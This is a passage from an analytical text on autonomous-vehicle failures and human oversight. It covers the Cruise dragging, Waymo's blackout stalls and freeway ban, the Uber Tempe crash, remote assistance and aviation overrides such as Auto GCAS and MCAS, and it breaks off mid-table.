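| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over. |
| 5.8 | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good. |

The car could have avoided any contact with the pedestrian by braking as soon as she came back into its lane, but it sent its braking command about half a second later. It had more than doubled its speed while she was first crossing the lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for the possibility that they would collide.

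The car classified the collision as a side impact. The classification depended on the objects the car had been tracking just beforehand, and its bodywork hid much of the pedestrian from its laser scanners. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact to reach a minimal risk condition. Pulling over is reasonable after a real side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the road and may be hit again. Koopman suspects that public criticism also influenced the design. Two months earlier, a line of stationary Cruise cars had clogged streets in the city's North Beach district.

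The car waited a twentieth of a second before moving off. Remote staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. It dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries.

The technical analysis found no hardware or software failure. It conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, which makes this concession more credible.

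A check on the car's own movement ended the dragging. The woman's body held the car back, a front wheel spun, and the software treated the slip as a loss of control over the car's motion. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. This self-monitoring was useful even though the car never recognised that there was a person underneath it. A motive to protect itself would probably not have helped, because a car that had misclassified the collision as another vehicle hitting its side would have had even more reason to leave the lane.

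California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles on 2 November. The DMV says Cruise did not disclose the dragging when they met the day after the crash. Cruise also left it out of its first two reports to the federal regulator, NHTSA. Koopman argues that this concealment, more than the crash itself, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations.

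His technical advice is that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it. It should also wait briefly for confirmation from remote staff. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that doing so could have avoided the dragging entirely.

Zoox cars had the same hazard as Cruise's. In May 2025 Zoox recalled software that, in rare cases, could let a stationary car move off after it had lost track of a person lying next to it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff. This would help after a collision, but not if someone had fallen beside the car.

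### The San Francisco power cut

Waiting for a person is a sensible rule for one car after a collision, but it works less well when hundreds of cars are waiting for the same few people.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in uncertain cases a car could request confirmation from a remote worker before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It attributes the cars' delays to a sudden increase in confirmation requests, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

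Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator a fuller account. Some signals were dark from noon, but the cars had little trouble for the first few hours. Waymo started recalling cars at about 3 pm because of power cuts at its own premises. At about 5 pm the number of requests began to rise far above the usual level, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

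Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. (KQED reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, apparently confusing stops with cars.) The count of stops includes some ordinary traffic delays, so it overstates the problem with dark signals, but it leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes.

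Waymo initially refused to publish these figures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative at a hearing on 9 January mentioned only a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed first responders.

City officials described a more serious problem. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called the line 31 times. Waymo staff or tow trucks had to collect cars 62 times, and first responders moved a car themselves twice. At a city hearing in March, a supervisor showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during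 December power outage* (2026).

A backlog can build up quickly when many cars ask for help at once. KQED reports 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so the operators can answer 140 a minute between them. If every car asks for help once every half hour, 100 requests arrive each minute and few cars wait long. If 800 of the cars are in a blackout and ask every five minutes instead, the total rises to about 233 requests a minute, and the queue grows by more than 90 cars in the first minute.

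Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Waymo could have suspended the service before the queue built up. But the software contributed too, since it determined when a car would wait. At the March hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain acknowledged that the system's "cautious approach" to dark signals was part of the problem, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

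Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dead signals. Staff can also mark a whole region as having a power cut, so that cars there request help less often and cross more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but if the cars misjudge some gaps in traffic, remote workers will catch fewer of those mistakes.

The city's emergency and fire departments also asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" alerts into its software, but Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing. From 1 July 2026, a California law required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

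Cars designed to protect themselves from damage would have been more likely to wait for confirmation before entering a junction full of unpredictable traffic. A fear signal that rises with uncertainty, like the one in SAGE, could have risen in hundreds of cars at the same time.

### Wuhan, and why fleets fail together

On 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the stoppages began at 8:57 pm, with minor collisions but no injuries. Reuters (2026) cited a traffic officer who said at least 100 cars were affected. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so the failure may have affected about a tenth of its fleet there.

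Some passengers could not easily get away. One told Insurance Journal (2026) that his car stopped suddenly on an expressway and he was stuck for nearly two hours. Another saw a message on the car's screen saying staff would arrive within five minutes, according to AP, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually opened the door and left.

Police blamed a "system failure" after a preliminary investigation, but did not name the part or program that had failed. At the start of April the investigation was still under way and Baidu had not explained the cause, which could have been a shared server, a software update or something else. If the cars stopped because they detected the failure, each one may have carried out its fallback as designed. A wish to survive would not have kept them moving if they could no longer drive. It might have made a car that could still drive prefer the hard shoulder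 to a traffic lane, but a rule to protect its passengers could have done the same.

The San Francisco and Wuhan failures have the same structure as a single fault that disables both of a car's brake units. The rest of a fleet can make up for the failure of one car, but not for the failure of a power grid, remote staff or software that every car depends on.

Suppose each of 800 cars in a city is stopped in traffic for a thousandth of the time. If the cars fail independently, 0.8 are stopped on average, and the chance that ten or more are stopped at any given moment is about 1 in 70 million. If a shared cause instead stops all 800 together for a thousandth of the time, the average is still 0.8, but all 800 are stopped for nearly nine hours a year.

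Reporting only the average would hide this difference. The harm also grows faster than the number of cars. Traffic can steer around one stopped car, but a second may block the way round, and the resulting jam delays the truck coming to collect them. Each car then waits longer and causes more disruption in the meantime. Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some of the cars in San Francisco were blocking other driverless cars. He pointed out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

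A company has to test its fallback on the whole fleet as well as on a single car. It could limit how many cars enter an area, stagger software updates so that a bad one affects only some cars, or have one person make a decision that applies to every car at a junction where the traffic lights are out. But if that person marks the wrong district as having a power cut, every car there becomes less cautious at once.

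### Driving into flood water and smoke

Many of the cars in San Francisco stopped when they could have carried on, but on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down before driving in. The current swept it into a creek, and Electrek (2026) reports that recovering it took days. Another Waymo car had been involved in a flood incident in the city about two weeks earlier.

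Slowing down is a good default for many hazards, but it helps much less in a flood. A car floats at any speed once it displaces its own weight in water. A 2,200 kg car with an underside of 8 square metres floats when the water is about 28 centimetres above its floor. Water leaking in will eventually sink it, but the current may carry it away first.

Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles, saying that it slowed for possible flood water on faster roads but did not stop. Waymo left the entry for the cause blank in its recall report. The software may have required stronger evidence before stopping on a fast road because stopping there is itself dangerous.

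On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive, narrowing their operational design domain. Waymo was still developing the final remedy in May, when NHTSA told it in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) to submit an amended report describing that remedy. The restrictions should keep cars away from places likely to flood, but they will not help where a flood is unexpected, so the cars still need to stop when they detect deep water.

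A motive to protect itself, such as a large penalty for its own loss, might well have made this car stop, because it had detected the danger and was the thing most obviously at risk. But a large penalty for entering deep water would have worked equally well, and Waymo needs one anyway to protect passengers. Self-preservation also doesn't reliably keep drivers out of floods, since people who want to live still drive into them and drown.

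Zoox's cars could fail to detect heavy smoke. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into smoke hiding a fire scene that nobody had marked off with cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how the car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and firefighters put out cones across two of the three lanes.

Zoox recalled the software in all 105 affected cars and released an update on 15 July. The company found no injuries and no similar event in its records, but its search may have missed cases where a car drove through smoke without detecting it and nothing else went wrong. A self-preservation goal would not have helped the car before it detected the danger.

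Waymo issued a recall after its cars drove into motorway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons. The car might fail to recognise the zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway. Giving more priority to avoiding damage could make the second problem worse, by sending the car away from traffic and towards people working on the road.

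In July, the top US road safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and told companies to address it quickly (Reuters, *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, 2026).

### Alternatives to a bare stop

*When Stopping Fails*, a June 2026 survey by Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, argues that a car should be able to cooperate with the people around it when it is unsure, instead of just stopping. The survey collects 11 published reports of problems from 2022 to 2026 and classifies them as failures of perception, planning or control. In one, from Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until first responders moved the car.

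They propose several additions to the driving system:

- Perception that recognises police officers, firefighters and road workers, and interprets their gestures.
- Planning that can follow a spoken instruction such as "pull over at the curb", after checking that it is safe and lawful.
- Estimates of how likely the car is to have misunderstood an instruction, or to have taken it from someone without authority.
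- Better remote guidance, and in some cases remote driving, when the car cannot resolve the situation itself.

Tandon and colleagues did not build or test such a system. Their evidence that it could work comes from earlier studies, including one in which software recognised almost 97% of traffic controllers' gestures in about 0.6 seconds. Those tests used a limited set of gestures in controlled conditions. Smoke, darkness or a firefighter carrying equipment could make recognition much harder. Even at 97% accuracy, a fleet that encountered 1,000 gestures a day would misread about 30.

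The 11 reports show that stopping can cause serious problems, but not how often. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. Some of the reports are general complaints about repeated stops, and one concerns a delivery robot. In others, the car did not stop when it should have, and in one of these it drove away from police officers. The survey also attributes the Cruise pedestrian's additional injuries to a sudden stop, but Koopman's timeline contradicts this, because the dragging began when the car moved again.

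Their proposals would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. A car that understood gestures might have cleared the way for the Austin ambulance, or obeyed a firefighter warning it away from the smoke. In San Francisco, it could have followed a police officer directing traffic at a dark junction, but most junctions probably had no officer. In Wuhan, a car whose driving system had failed might have been unable to act on any instruction.

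The Cruise car started to move 0.05 seconds after it stopped, much too soon for a bystander to intervene. It then kept moving for about seven seconds, so it might have stopped earlier if it had been able to respond to someone shouting or banging on its side. More remote guidance would not have prevented the backlog in San Francisco unless Waymo had also hired more people to answer its cars' requests or reduced how often the cars needed help.

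## How people take over from a machine

Hiring more people shortens the queue of cars waiting for help, but each person still has to make the right decision. The difficulty depends on where they are. Someone in the driver's seat may have stopped paying attention. A remote worker has to judge the road from video, and a police officer standing beside the car has to get it to follow instructions.

### The ironies of automation

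The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the driver's problem in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation", which was mainly about factories and chemical plants. Designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and ask the same person to watch the machine in case it fails. The operator therefore has to take over when conditions are unusual and the job is at its hardest.

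Watching a machine prepares people badly for taking over from it. Bainbridge cited wartime research on radar operators, which found that people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Skills also fade without practice. Someone who suddenly takes over must also work out what the process has been doing for the past few minutes, which they would already know if they had been controlling it.

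The more reliable a machine is, the harder it is for a person to keep watching it attentively. Suppose a car averages 30 mph and needs its driver to step in once every 100 miles. A person who drives for an hour a day will step in about twice a week and stay alert. If the car needs help only once every 10,000 miles, the same person will go about 333 days between interventions. The second car may still crash less often because it so rarely needs its driver, but when it does, the driver is much less likely to be ready.

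Carmakers try to solve this with reminders to look at the road and hold the wheel. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues, who worked with Volvo, tested reminders on a track. After half an hour of nearly perfect automated driving, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a bin bag in the way. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had told them that the system had limits and that they were responsible for the driving. These drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the object.

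Drivers also get used to reminders. In a 2024 IIHS study, people drove Teslas with driver assistance for a month. They learned to respond to the reminders more quickly, but fitted more distracting activities between them.

### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time in a level 3 car from the car's request until the driver first brakes or steers. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, whose reported averages ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, and found an overall average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

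Many of those studies staged emergencies, which make people hurry. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong. The drivers' times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and they took longer when they had been reading than when they had not.

A driver can grab the wheel without knowing what is around the car. Zhenji Lu and colleagues measured that knowledge in 2017 by showing 34 people animated motorway scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asking them to reconstruct what they had seen. Their placement of the other cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

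| What the driver can do | Time needed | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Start to brake or steer | 2.7 s | 98 m |
| Place the surrounding cars | 7–12 s | 250–430 m |
| Judge their relative speeds | 20 s or more | 720 m or more |
| Steer steadily | 35–40 s | 1.3–1.4 km |

The figures come from different experiments, so they are only a rough guide to what one driver would experience. People who watched Lu's animations were also concentrating from the start, so a driver who has to put down a book would probably need longer.

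UN rules give a level 3 driver 10 seconds to take over. That is enough time for most people to take the wheel and roughly enough to notice where the other cars are, but not enough to judge how fast a car is approaching in the next lane. A driver who has just taken over would therefore usually be safer slowing down in lane than swerving around something. A quick takeover can be worse than none if the driver swerves into another car when the machine would have braked safely.

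### The Tempe crash

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had a paid operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report on the crash in 2019.

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her, when it was more than 100 metres away. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, which it needed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from crossings.

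The software detected an imminent crash 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms. Uber had also programmed the car not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent a collision, so with 0.2 seconds left it only sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

It was too late for the car to stop, but braking hard immediately would have reduced the speed of the impact. From 69 km/h, with 22 metres left and braking at 7 m/s², the car would have hit Herzberg at about 28 km/h. The car had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 16 km/h in the others.

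Both kinds of hard braking were unavailable, so Uber was relying on the operator. Her phone had been streaming a television programme, and she had spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact, started to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and braked afterwards. An attentive driver could probably have avoided Herzberg, but nobody could have done so in response to the car's alert, which came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

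The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate safety planning, poor supervision of its operators, and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. The operator had ridden the same route dozens of times, and Uber had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one. This is very close to what Bainbridge described, although it doesn't excuse the operator for watching a programme. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking switched on.

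### Remote assistance and remote driving

Any help for a driverless taxi usually comes from a control room. In remote assistance, a remote operator advises the machine, which still drives, while in remote driving the operator steers and brakes. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 which of the two they used.

Most of them allow only assistance. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, can only advise a lorry, and that a lorry that gets no answer should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

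Waymo described a similar arrangement in a letter published alongside Interiano's. About half of the 70 or so assistants on duty at any time are in the Philippines, and a senior team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police. When a car needs information, it sends a question to the next free assistant, who normally replies within seconds. The assistants do not watch particular cars. The question may be whether the car is clean or how to get around an obstacle. The car can reject the answer, and in one of Waymo's examples it delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

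Waymo also has a tool for a car that has stopped in a fast lane beside the shoulder. A specialist can make the car move forward at 2 mph, with the steering held at set angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, according to its reply to Markey. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot then exceed 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

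Tesla's remote drivers have had at least three crashes. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the company's reports of two. In July 2025 an operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 an operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Each car had a safety monitor on board who evidently did not stop it in time. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the third. An operator was getting a car out of a dead-end street in May 2026 when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

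Electrek points out that every remote intervention in these crash reports ended in a collision, which is inevitable because companies file the reports only after a crash. Tesla does not publish how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often these takeovers end in a crash. The 10 mph speed limit keeps such crashes mild, since a car at that speed has about a tenth of the kinetic energy it has at 31 mph (50 km/h).

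None of the seven companies would disclose how often people help their cars, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The rate can't be worked out from staffing figures either. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives a weekly total of over four million miles, or about 340 miles for every hour that an assistant is on duty. If each answer took 30 seconds, assistants who were constantly busy would answer about once every three miles, but the actual rate could be far lower.

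The engineer Missy Cummings believes the companies keep the number of requests for remote help secret because it would show how limited their cars are, Futurism reports. Waymo says the number would mislead people because its cars resolve most questions before anyone replies. That is a reason to publish both the number of requests and the number of answers the cars used. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together. The crash rates of Waymo's cars already include the good and bad effects of its assistants, but only for the present level of help.

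### What delay costs in metres

Sending video to a remote worker and a command back to the vehicle takes time. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Tesla gave no figure. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

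Suppose the connection to a remote driver has a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, and the driver takes one second to react to a hazard. The car travels the following distances before it starts to brake.

| Speed | During the delay alone (0.3 s) | Including the reaction (1.3 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 1.2 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 5.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 4.2 m | 18 m |
| 108 km/h | 9 m | 39 m |

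With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, the car would travel another 0.9 metres at 10 mph and another 6 metres at 108 km/h. May Mobility, another driverless vehicle company, reported a one-way delay of up to 500 milliseconds.

Waymo is right that its system is less sensitive to such delays, because the car keeps driving and avoiding collisions while it waits. But advice can go out of date too. If a reply takes five seconds, a car approaching a junction at 50 km/h travels 69 metres before it arrives, so an assistant's opinion that a gap in traffic is large enough is of little use. Remote assistance works better for facts that change slowly, such as whether a street is closed.

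### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how remote advice about a stopped school bus went wrong in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A stopped bus seems well suited to remote advice because it stays put for a while.

A school bus in Texas was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, as state law requires. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hit. The NTSB is still investigating and has not yet determined the probable cause.

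The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The assistant was in Michigan, so the assistant's answer has little to do with Waymo's use of staff abroad. A delay of a fraction of a second also seems unlikely to explain it, because both the car and the bus were standing still. The assistant may have misread the picture or the question.

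All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is easier when the car can detect the danger itself, as with the cyclist in Waymo's example. A car that asks a question because it is unsure has less to check the answer against, but it need not discard its own evidence. Suppose the car puts the probability of an active school bus at 70%, and assistants give the wrong answer 5% of the time. After a "No", the probability is

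(0.7 × 0.05) ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 11%

An 11% chance of driving past children is much too high when waiting takes about a minute. The car could stay where it is and ask a second assistant. If that assistant also answers "No", and the two make mistakes independently, the chance falls to about 0.6%. The car can then wait a little longer or creep forward while checking for children.

As can happen in the off-switch game when the operator is fallible, the car was doing the right thing until it deferred.

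Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to correct their behaviour around school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* adds that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. In January, better detection of stop arms would have helped only if the car had also acted on what it detected instead of the assistant's answer.

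### Orders from police and firefighters

People in the street did not ask to supervise a driverless car, and may be dealing with an emergency. They can try to direct the car with gestures, call the company, or move the car themselves, as they did during the San Francisco power cut and when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin. Moving the car takes someone away from the emergency and depends on the vehicle's controls. A Waymo car has a steering wheel and pedals, but the taxi that Zoox built for driverless use has neither.

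California has tried to make such overrides easier. Besides the 30-second limit for connecting first responders to a person, the law that applies from 1 July 2026 requires a two-way voice link in the car so that an officer beside it can talk to the company's staff. Emergency officials can also send the company a message marking an area on the map, and it then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. If a driverless car breaks a traffic law, the police can issue a notice to the manufacturer.

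The company can check who sent a message through an official channel, but this method is slow. At 50 km/h a car can travel 1.7 kilometres in two minutes, so an officer who needs a car to stop immediately still has to raise a hand.

Waymo's cars have had trouble with hand signals. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car site's summary of the recall filings, describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing vehicles then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

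The car seems to have treated the order as lasting only while it could detect the officer. A car could instead treat the order like a factory robot's emergency stop and wait until the officer waves it on. It would then need another way to resume driving if the officer walks away, such as asking a remote assistant after a minute.

The car also has to decide whose signals to obey. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what should happen if someone who is not a police officer waves the car through a red light. One answer is that the car should require much stronger evidence of authority for a signal to go than for a signal to stop. Entering a junction on a stranger's signal could kill someone, so the car should still check for traffic even when the person appears to have authority. Stopping for a stranger usually does little harm, although pranksters could abuse this or someone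 could use it to trap a passenger.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

Autonomous cars must also obey traffic cones, which are placed by people who may be working further along the road. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a "traffic break", in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Hogan stayed behind the police cars during his first traffic break, although it confused him.

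On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

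Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May for the same reason, recalled its software in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The recall evidently did not fix the problem, as AutoSpies counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns junctions where people direct traffic, and Waymo had finished installing an update for it on 6 November. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still developing a remedy.

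Waymo points out that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Both points are compatible with the department's decision. Eleven incidents in six weeks without an injury are weak evidence about the risk to road workers, because a car that enters a closed lane may harm nobody until it meets a crew. The overall crash rate is also weak evidence, since construction zones make up a small part of the driving. Under the ban, some passengers will travel on the freeway with a human driver instead, and the resulting harm is hard to estimate.

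Waymo is still testing on freeways outside California with trained specialists behind the wheel. These specialists will face the problem Bainbridge described, staying ready for something that seldom happens, but they know which hazard to expect.

### Conditions for a working override

An override works only if several conditions hold at once, and these cases show how each can fail.

- **The person knows that the machine needs overriding.** The operator in Tempe was looking down, and the track-test drivers who hit the obstacle were looking straight at it.
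- **They have time to act.** Uber's alert gave the operator 0.2 seconds, and many cars in the San Francisco power cut waited in a queue for an answer.
- **They know enough to choose the right action.** The assistant in Michigan gave a wrong answer about the school bus, and Tesla's operator in Houston could not see the tree stump.
- **The machine recognises their right to give the order and acts on it.** Waymo's car lost track of the officer's order to stop in May, and another failed to stay behind the police on Interstate 280.

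If each of the four conditions holds 95% of the time, and they fail independently, the override works about 81% of the time. A person who prevents four out of five of the crashes the machine would otherwise cause is well worth having. But if the designers have removed the machine's own braking because that person is there, as Uber did, nothing is left to prevent the other crashes.

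## When the machine may overrule the person

A machine with the power to overrule a distracted, unconscious or reckless person can prevent crashes like the one in Tempe, but it can also cause crashes if it acts on bad data. Aviation has a well-documented example of each outcome.

### Pulling an F-16 away from the ground

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they don't notice the danger, or can't avoid it, in time. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, who studied test pilots' trust in automation, list disorientation and blackouts in hard turns among the causes. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an article on the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System that the company developed with the US Air Force and NASA. The system works in five steps:

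1. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain.
3. As long as the path clears the ground by a set margin, it does nothing.
4. At the last moment when the recovery would still work, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up.
5. Once the aircraft is clear, it returns control to the pilot.

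Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres per second, so it loses about 177 metres of height every second. If rolling upright takes one second and the pull-up uses another 450 metres, the system must act about 630 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. A pilot who takes two seconds to react would need a warning at about 980 metres, when many pilots would still be planning to pull up by themselves. Warnings would therefore produce more false alarms, and an unconscious pilot would not respond to them. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011) argued that any large further reduction in crashes would require a system that takes control.

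The designers ranked three requirements for the system: first, to do no harm; second, to stay out of the pilot's way; and third, to avoid the ground. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter organisation, expresses the second requirement as activating only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction* explains that the system therefore does nothing unless it is sure that the danger is real and that acting would help. Needless pull-ups could disorient pilots or lead them to switch the system off. Pilots can also cancel a recovery with a paddle switch on the control stick.

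Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither organisation dates its total, so the present figure may be higher. One of those saved was a student who blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona. The system began to roll his aircraft upright, and he regained consciousness in time to pull up harder himself.

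### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's larger engines made it handle differently from earlier 737s when its nose was high. Boeing added a program called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

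On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air Flight 610. The final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee describes how MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used a switch to bring it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later. This happened more than 20 times. Soon after the captain handed over to his first officer, the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

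A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and completed the flight. The override therefore worked, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the second crew had to work out the problem amid several other warnings. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A US congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator.

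On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. This crew knew about the cut-off switches and used them, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopia's accident investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed but objected that their report gave too little attention to the crew's actions, which included leaving the engines at take-off power. Even if the NTSB is right, the crew had identified the problem and still could not escape it, which is strong evidence against the design.

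The US Federal Aviation Administration allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, with changes to MCAS and new simulator training for pilots.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
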